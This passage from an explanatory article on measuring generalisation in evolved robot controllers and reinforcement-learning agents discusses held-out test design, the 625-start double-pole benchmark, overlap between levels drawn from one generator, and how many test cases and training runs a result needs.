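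Redrawing had looked like a good remedy in the T-maze, but it did badly here. One likely reason is that each generation drew its four cases from the same pool of 30. Over 1,500 generations, every case came up about 200 times, and none of them showed the robot a different arena or angle. Pagliuca and colleagues, by contrast, drew new cases from the full range in one of their pole-balancing conditions. However, ProGAb's controllers had the same narrow experience, and the experiment doesn't explain why they lost so much less.

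### Why a non-significant drop is not equality

Pinville and colleagues report that ProGAb's fall from 170 to 150 cases in the T-maze was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), nor was its fall from 2.63 to 2.23 balls (p = 0.11). They present the T-maze result as evidence that the controllers generalise. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. A high value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a substantial one.

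With only 20 runs and widely varying results, this kind of test often misses real differences. In the same experiment, the difference between a median of 80 cases and a median of 153 was not significant either (p = 0.15). Since the test can miss a difference of 73 cases, it can't rule out a loss of 20. To support a claim of equality, experimenters have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the data exclude anything larger.

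### Few cases and missing tests

Pinville and colleagues tabulated 12 earlier papers on evolved robots, published between 1995 and 2011. Six scored controllers on a single case, and none listed more than ten cases. Four showed no separate test, including one by two of Pinville's co-authors.

The other eight papers look better in the table than they should, because in at least two of them some of the final test cases might already have come up during evolution. We can't tell from 12 chosen papers how common these practices were across the field, but they show that published work could report success after trying a controller in one setting.

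### Making the training more varied

The idea of redrawing cases every generation came from Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). Jakobi wanted to evolve controllers in a simulator and then run them on a real robot. Every simulator has inaccuracies, and evolution tends to find controllers that exploit them.

Controllers can also exploit noise added to a simulator if the noise is constant. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues had made simulated sensors noisier than real ones in every trial. Some controllers came to depend on the extra noise and failed badly on the real robot.

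Jakobi's solution was to vary the simulation between trials. He slightly varied features that represent something real, such as the speed of a wheel for a given motor signal, so a controller had to tolerate errors in the model. He varied features with no real counterpart much more, so a controller that relied on them would do well in some trials and badly in others, lowering its average score.

Jakobi tested this on a T-maze in which the robot had to turn towards the side where it had passed a light. The simulation didn't contain a junction. It moved the robot from the end of one corridor into the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. In each trial, he replaced the sensor readings from that stretch of wall with different arbitrary values. He also varied the width and length of the corridor, the robot's starting angle and the length of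 the lit section.

A typical evolved controller then ran on a real Khepera, a wheeled robot about six centimetres across, and turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than the simulated corridors, which ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres. With too much variation, however, the method produces no reliable controller.

How often the conditions change also matters, as it did for the simple algorithm in Pagliuca and Nolfi's experiments. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, evolved pole-balancing controllers for a track with varying slope and friction. Each run had a budget of 50 million episodes, and the final test used 1,000 random cases. The table gives the best average under each schedule of change.

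| Training cases | Cases per controller | Steps balanced on new cases, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never change | 200 | 659 |
| Change every generation | 25 | 710 |
| Change every 100 generations | 25 | 760 |

With one fixed training case, no setting averaged more than 96 steps. Adding fixed cases helped up to about 200 cases, after which the harm from having fewer generations outweighed the gain. The figures in the table are slightly too high, because Milano and colleagues picked the best settings using the same 1,000 test cases. The order of the last two rows still looks reliable, because with 25 cases and the best mutation rate, the worst result from changing the cases every 100 generations was better than the best result from changing them every generation.

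Milano and colleagues tested whether changing conditions just gives evolution more chances to encounter a favourable environment. They took populations at several stages and evolved copies of each in 100 different environments. Early on, the copies improved by similar amounts in all of them, which counts against this explanation. Controllers changed more over the generations, in both genes and behaviour, when conditions changed every 100 generations. They suggest that new conditions make new mutations useful, but that evolution needs some stability to build on them. The rate of change correlated with performance (r ≈ 0.5), although that doesn't establish which caused which.

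### What variety costs

A controller trained for many situations may do worse in the most important one. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) varied the robot's body instead of its surroundings. They evolved controllers on 1 to 64 versions of a body, with different leg lengths for the walking robots and different pole lengths and masses for a cart.

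For the four-legged Ant, going from 1 training body to 64 raised the number of bodies the controllers could handle well from 14 to 112, but lowered the median reward on the standard body from 1,482 to 562. Walker2D, a two-legged robot, lost a similar proportion of its reward on the standard body, with the average falling from 2,420 to 843. Its controllers gained less, and never handled as many as 30 bodies well.

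The cart with a single pole didn't show this loss in performance on the standard body. Controllers trained on 64 versions handled 69% of a large test set of bodies, compared with 37% for those trained on one, and the controllers trained on 64 still had the best possible median score on the standard cart. So the loss seems to depend on how much the bodies conflict in the control they require. Some of it may also come from less training on the standard body, because the algorithm trained on one body per generation for at most 5,000 generations, and controllers with 64 bodies to learn spent far fewer of those generations on the standard one.

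For the harder robots, a "generalist" was often a set of two or more networks. When progress stalled, the algorithm set aside the bodies on which its current controller did badly and later evolved a separate controller for them. With 64 Ant bodies, this produced 2.3 networks on average. Anyone using such a set has to know which network suits each robot, which would not be necessary with a single general controller.

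### Equal training rewards, unequal agents

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, and a large neural network can make it harder to notice. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small grid mazes. The highest possible reward was 2.1. One type of agent used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, and the other used a plain fully connected network. The table shows average rewards in the simplest mazes for the best three agents of each type.

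| Training mazes | Reward in training, both types | New mazes, convolutional | New mazes, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The training reward is the same in every row, so it can't be used to predict which agents will cope with a new maze. The convolutional network does better on new mazes, probably because its filters can recognise an object wherever it lies, and the object's value doesn't depend on its position.

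Zhang and colleagues tested how much the agents could memorise by randomising the rewards. In each training maze, a coin flip decided whether each object kept its value or took the opposite one, and the result stayed fixed for that maze. There was no rule to learn, so an agent could only do well by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still collected a training reward of about 2.0, but they averaged −0.1 on new mazes.

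Researchers who tested agents on their training games often added randomness to guard against memorisation. They might start the agent in an unusual position or use "sticky actions", which sometimes replace the agent's chosen action with its previous one. These methods can detect some memorisation. For example, Brute, a program that searches for a good fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games, but a few sticky actions are enough to disrupt it.

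Zhang and colleagues found that random starts and sticky actions did not reveal overfitting in agents trained on only ten mazes. When tested on those same mazes with one or both kinds of randomness, the agents still scored highly. They were robust to the randomness but did not generalise to new mazes. An agent that has memorised a maze may still recover from a small disturbance, because it can see where it is and step back onto its route. Using the same kinds of randomness during training improved results on new mazes only a little.

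### How many levels are enough?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how the gap between training and test performance shrinks as the number of training levels grows. They built CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The team trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level in every episode, all for 256 million time steps. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small convolutional network and a deeper one.

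| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the small network, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels falls from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to less than two with 16,000. Its training score also falls, because it can't learn thousands of levels as thoroughly as it can memorise a hundred. Someone who chose between these agents by training score would pick the one trained on 100 levels, which does worst on new levels.

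With 100 training levels, the deeper network overfits as badly as the shallower one, but it needs far fewer levels to generalise well. With 4,000, the gap between its training and test scores is already below two points. A larger network therefore doesn't necessarily overfit more, despite its greater capacity to memorise.

These numbers don't apply to other games. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the deeper network with an added memory still had a gap of about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins to collect, the gap had nearly gone by 6,400 levels, but scores on both old and new levels kept rising with more levels. Cobbe and colleagues think a larger set contains a better spread of easy and hard levels, which helps the agent learn skills it can use everywhere.

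Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap between training and test performance with the number of training levels fixed at 500. Standard remedies from supervised learning helped, such as penalising large weights or masking random patches of the image. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them. Zhang and colleagues got little benefit from random starts and sticky actions, but the games and kinds of randomness were different, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary between environments. They used randomness to train better agents and measured every improvement on levels the agent had never seen, so their result does not support relying on randomness as a test.

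### Where this stands now

In at least part of the field, researchers now routinely test agents on levels not used in training. They still train agents on 200 Procgen levels and test them on others, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects and found that 11 tested on levels kept out of training.

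Keshari's own experiments show that the gap can still mislead. He compared trained agents with a player that picks every action at random. In a game called Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps completed about 69% of the training levels, while random play completed 35%. On new levels the agents completed 30% and random play 32%. The agents had plainly learned something about the training levels, but none of it gave a measurable advantage on new ones. Agents trained for 8 million steps had done about equally badly on new levels, so the extra training seems to have improved only the training score. (The longer runs also collected experience from more copies of the game at once, so training time wasn't the only difference.)

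The 8-million-step agents show that a small gap can accompany poor performance. When they sampled actions according to their policies' probabilities, their gap in Heist was about 15 percentage points. When they always took the most probable action, the gap was only 7 points, but they completed just 5% of new levels, far fewer than random play did. Keshari's agents were weaker than fully trained ones, and he tested only eight of Procgen's 16 games, so these results are more useful for interpreting gaps than for judging what the best current methods can do.

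Training in a single environment still produces agents that do poorly in new ones. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, kept improving in their training environment while their rewards in unseen ones stayed low. Like ProGAb, the paper's method uses a few validation environments to guide training. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the reward function according to how well the agent does in those environments, and the resulting agents coped better with changes in mass, friction or gravity.

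Sufficiently varied training can also produce agents that succeed in new situations. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a single drone-racing policy, trained on many different tracks, that flies unseen tracks without further training, in simulation and on a real drone.

A high score on new cases is strong evidence of generalisation only if those cases differ substantially from the training cases. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found almost no generalisation gap in language models trained by reinforcement learning, and suggests the likely reason is repetition within the datasets, which makes unseen questions a weak test.

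## Which cases to hold out

Test cases have to match the claim someone wants to make about the agent, so the claim should come first. It should specify a distribution, meaning the situations in which the agent has to work and how common each one is. "This car can drive itself" might refer to the streets where it trained, to other streets in the same city, or to another city in the rain, and each version needs different test cases. Kirk and colleagues use driving as an example because developers may only be able to train in certain cities and weather, but need the car to cope in others.

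Pagliuca and Nolfi evolved drivers for a car-racing simulator, and their best one scored 5,078, compared with 4,659 for the best hand-written driver available. The score is roughly the number of metres covered in 200 seconds, with penalties for leaving the track or spinning. Every episode used the same circuit but started at a different point on it. The result is therefore evidence that the evolved driver is faster on that circuit wherever it starts, but it is little evidence about other circuits.

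### Four kinds of new case

The easiest test cases to make are new draws from the training distribution. Pagliuca and colleagues evolved some of their pole-balancing controllers from random starts, then tested them on 1,000 new starts from the same range. With the simple algorithm that ranks parents and copies together, the best controllers scored perfectly on eight random starts during evolution but averaged 0.906 on the new ones, where 1 means the poles always stayed up. Because the range was the same, the drop came from selecting controllers that had drawn lucky starts. Success on new draws shows that the agent has done more than memorise its training cases. It supports a claim about average performance over the training range, but not about performance outside it.

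A second option is to hold out new combinations of familiar values. Pagliuca and colleagues evolved controllers on eight fixed starts, each with only one disturbance. Three of the algorithms produced controllers with perfect scores on those starts, but these controllers averaged 0.72, 0.79 and 0.82 on 1,000 random starts that disturbed everything at once. The new combinations may not explain the whole drop, because the random starts also set the poles rotating, which none of the eight did.

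Kirk and colleagues call this kind of test combinatorial interpolation. Success is evidence that an agent can combine things it learned separately, as when a robot that learned to stack blocks builds an arrangement it never practised. The test is harder if training linked the factors tightly. An agent that trained with long poles only on slippery tracks had no chance to learn that length and friction can vary independently.

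Test cases can also have values outside the training range. Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability*, evolved learning algorithms instead of individual controllers. Each candidate algorithm trained controllers on a cart with a one-metre pole, and the researchers then tested these controllers on poles from 0.1 to 3 metres long, in steps of 0.1 metres. The algorithm that did best on the one-metre pole averaged 0.871 there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.475 over all lengths. The algorithm that did best over all lengths averaged 0.570 over them, but only 0.770 on the one-metre pole.

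Success outside the training range supports a claim only about the values tested. A controller that handles a two-metre pole may still fail with a four-metre one, or with a two-metre pole on a slippery track. Kirk and colleagues note that a test becomes harder as more factors go beyond their training range.

The pole lengths were new to each controller, but evolution had already used them to select the algorithms, since the average over all lengths was one of its two fitness scores. Garau-Luis and colleagues used different random seeds for the search, the validation and the final test, which guards against luck in training, but they kept the same lengths. In a stricter test, they used an algorithm evolved on a simulated humanoid to train a four-legged robot. This algorithm scored 17% lower in the standard conditions and 13% lower across varied ones than a tuned version of soft actor-critic,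 the established algorithm from which the search had started. An algorithm evolved on the four-legged robot itself beat soft actor-critic by 15% and 10%. Some of this difference may arise because the search tried about 50,000 candidates on the humanoid and 200,000 on the four-legged robot.

Finally, an agent can fail just because it runs for longer than it did in training. In *When to be critical?*, Khajehabdollahi, Prosi and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated agents that searched for food in groups of 50. Agents lost energy by moving and gained it by eating, and their fitness was their average energy over a life of 2,000 steps. The researchers then ran the evolved populations for 50,000 steps to see whether their energy kept growing at the same rate.

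Fifty-four populations started with neural networks in a very orderly state. After evolution, 28 continued to do well in the longer test, 19 did badly, and seven belonged to neither group. Training fitness didn't predict which populations would fail. In the failing populations, the agents had learned to keep speeding up throughout their lives. This worked in training, where lives ended at step 2,000, but soon after that point the food they found no longer supplied enough energy to move so fast. The successful agents repeatedly sped up and slowed down. Another 54 populations started close to the boundary between order and disorder, and all but one of them did well in the longer test.

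A 50,000-step test supports claims about an agent's behaviour only up to 50,000 steps. To claim that the agent can run indefinitely, its designers need further argument, such as evidence that it keeps returning to the same few states.

### The 625 starting states

A standard test in double-pole balancing shows how much these choices matter. In *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks* (1996), Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt evolved controllers that balanced two poles without velocity readings. They counted a controller as a solution if it kept both poles up for 100,000 steps from the usual start and for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of 625 other starts, and Stanley and Miikkulainen later used the same criteria.

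The 625 starts are all the combinations of five values for each of four variables (5⁴ = 625). Pagliuca and colleagues give the values in physical units, here with the angles in degrees:

| Variable | Starting values |
|---|---|
| Cart position (m) | −1.944, −1.08, 0, 1.08, 1.944 |
| Cart velocity (m/s) | −1.215, −0.675, 0, 0.675, 1.215 |
| Long pole's angle (degrees) | −3.24, −1.8, 0, 1.8, 3.24 |
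| Long pole's angular velocity (degrees/s) | −7.74, −4.3, 0, 4.3, 7.74 |
| Short pole's angle and angular velocity | always 0 |

Stanley and Miikkulainen compared three methods over 20 runs each. Cellular Encoding, which evolves instructions for growing a network, produced controllers that balanced from an average of 300 starts. Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), which evolves neurons in separate groups and assembles networks from them, averaged 289, and NEAT averaged 286. These controllers counted as solutions although they failed, on average, from more than half of the starts.

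Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because no controller can save a cart that is about to run off the track. *Evolving Genes to Balance a Pole* (Nicolau, Schoenauer and Banzhaf, 2010) checked this for a single-pole version of the test. The controllers could only push left or right at full force, so the researchers searched every possible sequence of pushes for the first 60 steps. From 168 of the 625 starts, every sequence failed. A perfect controller could therefore pass at most 457, and some of those may become hopeless after step 60. The best controller in the study passed 422, which is 68% of all the starts but at least 92% of those that could be passed.

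Stanley and Miikkulainen give no such ceiling for two poles. But Pagliuca and colleagues' best controllers, evolved on random starts, later balanced the poles from an average of 893 of 1,000 starts in a range of similar width, so many of the failures on the 625 starts were probably avoidable.

The test has two other flaws. First, it decided when evolution stopped. In each generation, NEAT ran the test on the champion of its best species that had improved since the previous generation, and the run ended when a champion passed. The 625 starts therefore helped choose the controller, which makes them validation cases.

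Suppose ten unrelated controllers would each pass an average of 190 starts across many random sets of 625. Each would have about a 20% chance of reaching 200 on a particular set, and the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is about 90%. These figures don't apply directly to NEAT, because its successive champions are related and the starts form a fixed grid, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that some controller passes.

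Stopping at the first pass also affects the averages. No solution can score below 200, and a method that might have reached 400 with more time is stopped before it can. Stanley and Miikkulainen found no significant difference in generalisation between the three methods, but the stopping rule would tend to produce similar averages even if the methods differed in what they could eventually reach. The rule is better suited to their main comparison of how quickly each method reached the same standard. NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations, ESP 169,000 and Cellular Encoding 840,000.

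Nicolau and colleagues ran their single-pole test once, after evolution had ended. In one set of 50 runs, every run found a controller that balanced the pole for 120,000 steps from a random start. Their scores on the 625 test starts ranged from 3 to 422, with a median of 194. With a threshold of 200, more than half of these controllers would not have counted as solutions.

The grid's other flaw is that the short pole always starts upright and still, so two of the six starting variables never vary. A pole a tenth as long falls about three times as fast, so the controller has much less time to correct a bad start. Pagliuca and colleagues replaced the grid with 1,000 random starts that vary all six variables, and Pagliuca and Nolfi later used 500.

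### Grids, random samples and hand-built cases

Extending the grid to all six variables would require 5⁶ = 15,625 starts, because each added variable multiplies its size by five. A set of 500 random starts can vary any number of variables. If those starts are drawn from the distribution in the claim, average performance on them is also a direct estimate of the expected performance J, with a precision that depends on the sample size.

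The grid gives more weight to extreme values than uniform random sampling would. Of its 625 starts, 544 (87%) have at least one variable at its lowest or highest value. If the four variables were uniformly random, only about 34% of starts would have a variable in the outermost tenth of its range (5% at each end). The percentage of grid starts that a controller passes is therefore hard to compare with its success rate on random starts, even over the same range.

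Grids are better for locating failures. Nicolau and colleagues plotted their results and found that in many of the impossible starts, the pole was leaning far over and swinging further the same way. Their two best controllers also failed on starts close to these. One controller's failures were roughly symmetrical between left and right, but the other's were lopsided, which a random sample would have shown less clearly.

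Latin hypercube sampling is a compromise. It divides the range of each variable into equal slices and takes one value from each, which covers every variable evenly without testing every combination. Pagliuca and Nolfi mention it as a way to make average scores less noisy.

Random samples contain few examples of rare dangers. If a pole leans to the right, the controller has to push the cart to the right to get back under it, which is difficult when the cart is already near the right-hand end of the track and moving towards it. Suppose a start counts as dangerous if the cart's position, its velocity and the long pole's angle are all in the outermost eighth of their ranges on the same side. The chance of this is 2 × (1/8)³, or 1 in 256, so a sample of 500 starts would contain about two.

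A tester who cares about this danger should build several dozen such starts by hand and report them separately, because adding them to the random sample would lower the average by an arbitrary amount. The tester should also choose them from the physics of the task, before seeing any results. If the tester instead collects starts where one controller failed, that controller will look worse than its rivals even if all of them are equally good.

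### When one generator makes both sets

Training and test cases often come from the same level generator, and different seeds don't guarantee different cases. Suppose a generator accepts billions of seeds but can produce only 1,000 different mazes, all equally likely. Training on 200 seeds will cover about 181 of those mazes, so a new seed has an 18% chance of repeating one of them. An agent that solves every maze it has seen and 40% of the others will then score

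0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 40% ≈ 51%

51% is the right figure for a claim about mazes from this generator, because users will encounter repeats too. For a claim about mazes the agent hasn't seen, the right figure is 40%, because the 51% includes training mazes that leaked into the test.

Removing exact duplicates can still leave near-duplicates, such as mazes that are mirror images or differ only in the colour of a wall. The generator may also follow a pattern, such as always putting the exit on the east side. An agent that heads east would then do well on every new seed but fail in mazes from other sources. Testers can detect this by changing the generator's settings or using a second, independently written generator.

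Kirk and colleagues make a related criticism of generators that offer no control except the seed. The tester can choose how many levels to use for training, but can't test whether the agent copes with longer levels or new combinations of obstacles. They recommend generators that combine random seeds with adjustable settings. When an agent trains on nearly all the seeds, they think success on the few held out shows little more than that it hasn't memorised its levels. They would still make holding out seeds the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning, since it is better than testing on the training environment.

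In control tasks, test cases can overlap with training cases even when their starting states differ. Pagliuca and Nolfi point out that a controller evolved from a single starting state still has to balance the poles from every state it passes through during the episode. The controller may therefore have already handled a new starting state near the centre of the track thousands of times. Comparing the test starts with a log of the states visited in training would show how many are new.

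### What to report besides the average

An average can hide very different results. Pagliuca and colleagues' simple algorithm, trained on the eight fixed starts, produced controllers that averaged 0.821 on random starts, or 821 steps out of 1,000. The poles stayed up for the full 1,000 steps from 791 of the 1,000 starts, so the other 209 episodes must have lasted only about 140 steps on average, or less than three seconds. The success rate and the typical time to failure together describe these controllers much better than the average alone.

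To account for variation between training runs, Garau-Luis and colleagues scored each algorithm on its mean result minus the standard deviation across runs. This favours algorithms that reliably train good controllers, but it doesn't show whether a particular controller does badly in some cases.

A tester can find weak spots by breaking the results down by type of case. Suppose two controllers each succeed from 895 of 1,000 starts. Controller A succeeds from 855 of 900 ordinary starts (95%) but only 40 of 100 near the end of the track. Controller B succeeds from 89.5% of each type. If a user's carts start near the end of the track half the time, A's expected success rate falls to 67.5%, while B's stays at 89.5%. The user can work this out from the separate results, provided the starts within each type are similar to the user's own.

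Pagliuca and Nolfi list goals a designer might choose instead of a high average, including a good result in the worst case or the ability to tolerate the largest possible disturbance. The worst single case is uninformative if the range includes starts from which no controller can succeed. The worst type of case, or the worst result among starts known to be solvable, is usually more helpful.

### From a claim to a test set

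Suppose a workshop plans to build carts with two poles, each within 10% of its design length. Engineers have evolved a controller in simulation, using random starts and episodes of 1,000 steps. They varied the length of only one pole at a time, by up to 10% in either direction. They could prepare the test as follows.

1. **Write down the claim.** For example: "On simulated carts with both poles within 10% of their design length, the controller keeps the poles up for 100,000 steps from at least 80% of starts." The engineers also state the range of all six starting variables and say that every value in it is equally likely.
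2. **Look for impossible starts.** A planning program with full access to the positions and velocities searches for forces that would keep the poles up. If it succeeds, the start is possible. If it fails, the start remains in the test with the label "unknown", because the planner may have missed a solution.
3. **Separate the cases.** The training, validation and test starts come from separate random draws, and the engineers check that no seeds overlap.
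4. **Draw the main test from the claim itself, then add smaller sets to explain the result.** The sizes below are only for illustration, since the right number depends on the precision required.

| Cases | Length of episode | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random starts, both poles up to 10% off | 100,000 steps | Tests the claim |
| 300 random starts, one pole up to 10% off | 1,000 steps | Measures performance on new draws from the training distribution |
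| 300 random starts, both poles 10–20% off | 100,000 steps | Shows what happens if the workshop misses its target |
| 60 hand-built starts near the end of the track, with the cart moving and the long pole leaning outwards | 1,000 steps | Checks a known danger |

5. **Decide what to report before running anything.** This includes the success rate for each set, the times at which the poles fell, and the results by starting position and pole length.
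6. **Choose the controller, then run the test once.**

Suppose the controller succeeds from 93% of the starts with one pole off. In the main test, the poles are still up after 1,000 steps for 88% of starts, but after 100,000 steps for only 61%, so the claim of 80% is false. Having both poles off at once seems to lower the success rate by about five percentage points, and running for longer lowers it by another 27, so the engineers should probably look for a slow drift or a growing oscillation before they work on pole lengths. Once they use these results to change the controller, the 1,000 cases become validation cases, and the new version needs a fresh test set drawn from the same claim.

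## How many test cases and training runs are needed, and how often a test can be reused

If the engineers drew another 1,000 random starts from the same range, their controller's measured success rate would be slightly different. The number of starts they need depends on how large an error they can accept. Let p be an agent's true success rate over the stated distribution of cases, and suppose the measured rate must fall within ε = 0.05 of p with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95. Three standard formulas give very different answers for how many starts this requires.

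| Method | Formula | Cases needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.96² × 0.25 / ε² | 385 | The average roughly follows a bell curve |
| Hoeffding's bound | ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) | 738 | Every result lies between 0 and 1 |
| Chebyshev's bound | 1 / (4δε²) | 2,000 | The variance of a result is at most 0.25 |

For all three, the experimenters must draw the cases independently from the distribution in the claim, and must choose the agent without using them.

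The 0.25 in the first formula is the largest possible variance of a success-or-failure result, reached at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, 139 cases would be enough, but experimenters rarely know p in advance. The normal approximation works well for middling success rates but poorly for rates near 0 or 1. If an agent succeeds in all 385 cases, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, but an agent that fails 0.8% of the time would also succeed in all 385 about 5% of the time.

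Hoeffding's bound involves no approximation. It also covers scores other than success or failure, such as the fraction of 1,000 steps for which the poles stayed up. Chebyshev's bound needs the least information and still holds if the results depend on each other, provided they are uncorrelated, but it requires a much larger test.

For an ordinary report on one agent, 385 test cases are usually enough. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes 9,604 cases, even with the normal approximation. Extra episodes on the same case don't count towards the total.

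### One agent or a training method

These figures apply to one finished controller, which is all that matters to a workshop about to install it. When a paper recommends a training method, however, each training run is a single sample of what the method produces, and even a million test cases for one agent would not show how the next run will turn out.

Suppose experimenters carry out R training runs and test each resulting agent on E episodes, with a new case in every episode. The variance of the overall average is

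Var = (run variance)/R + (episode variance)/(R × E)

The run variance measures how much the trained agents' true averages differ, and the episode variance measures how much one agent's results vary from episode to episode. If the standard deviations are 0.10 between runs and 0.45 between episodes, the standard errors are as follows.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
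| 3 | 100 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.020 |

With three runs, using ten times as many test episodes barely reduces the error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only three agents. The last two rows both use 3,000 test episodes, but the error is almost two thirds lower with thirty runs. Thirty runs also take ten times as much training, which is the main reason people settle for three.

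The real difference is even larger, because experimenters have to estimate the spread between runs from the runs themselves. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier for a 95% interval is therefore 4.303 with three runs and 2.262 with ten, compared with 1.96 for very large samples. In the example, three runs would typically give an interval of about ±0.25 and thirty runs about ±0.04.

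A common mistake is to calculate the interval as if every episode came from a separate training run. With three runs of 1,000 episodes each, this gives a standard error of 0.008, about a seventh of the correct value. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports results from eight training runs with 100 test episodes per policy, and states that its intervals cover variation between episodes but not between runs.

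The formula also holds only if each run is tested on fresh cases. If all the agents face the same test cases, the chance selection of those cases affects every run alike, and more runs can't average it out. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. With 64 test maps, the uncertainty due to the maps alone exceeded five percentage points for the agents without memory, so no number of training runs could have brought the error below that for a claim about maps in general. For the difference between the two kinds of agent, the number of runs needed rose from 21 to 178 once the claim extended beyond the 64 maps.

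### How many runs researchers use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reported that reinforcement learning researchers typically used three to ten runs. Most published results on a benchmark in which agents learn 26 Atari games from two to three hours of play per game came from three or five runs.

One study trained five leading algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become stable. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took 100. For one pair of algorithms, the full data suggested that the published ranking was reversed.

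Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. Patterson and colleagues are wary of using it for a single task, because the lowest quarter of scores, which it discards, may contain the runs that failed. In nearly every environment they tried, the DQN algorithm occasionally produced disastrous agents, including some that learned to jump off a cliff immediately.

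Rare failures like these are easy to miss. On a task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including no bad run. In one such set of ten, several standard confidence intervals missed the true average because they were too high and too narrow. Patterson and colleagues found that 30 runs were enough to estimate the average well on this task, though even 30 would include no bad run about 21% of the time. In general, they advise that five runs are almost always too few for a strong claim and that 30 can be too few when the results are heavily skewed.

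They also repeated a well-known comparison between soft actor-critic and another algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running robot, using 30 runs instead of the original paper's five. When they followed the published description, soft actor-critic scored lower than reported and varied more. Its average matched the reported one only after they added an initial phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the code but not in the paper. The spread between runs matched most closely when they kept only the top five of 30 runs, although this doesn't establish that the original team selected its runs. With better settings for DDPG and no random phase for either algorithm, DDPG did at least as well as soft actor-critic and probably better.

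In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times each on 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, an experiment with three runs has about a one-in-three chance of including no failures.

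Tanaka and Mahmood also criticise the habit of reporting only a standard error or confidence interval. Both shrink as the number of runs grows, so a paper with 100 runs can report a very narrow interval around the average of a method that fails 30% of the time. They suggest also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, which doesn't shrink towards zero as runs are added.

A small sample can also make a result look more certain than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes results from 20 runs of each method on eight tasks. The typical 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, however, the interval from the first three runs was narrower than the one from all 20, because those three happened to give similar results.

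An experimenter can estimate the number of runs before starting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

15.7 × (run variance) / Δ²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for a spread between runs of 0.05, which its authors had measured in their own experiments. A five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. They add that many published gains are about two points and that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, and they include most of their own earlier results in the criticism.

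### Comparing agents on the same cases

Two agents are easier to compare if they face the same cases. Suppose agents A and B both attempt the same 500 mazes.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 360 | 40 |
| A fails | 15 | 85 |

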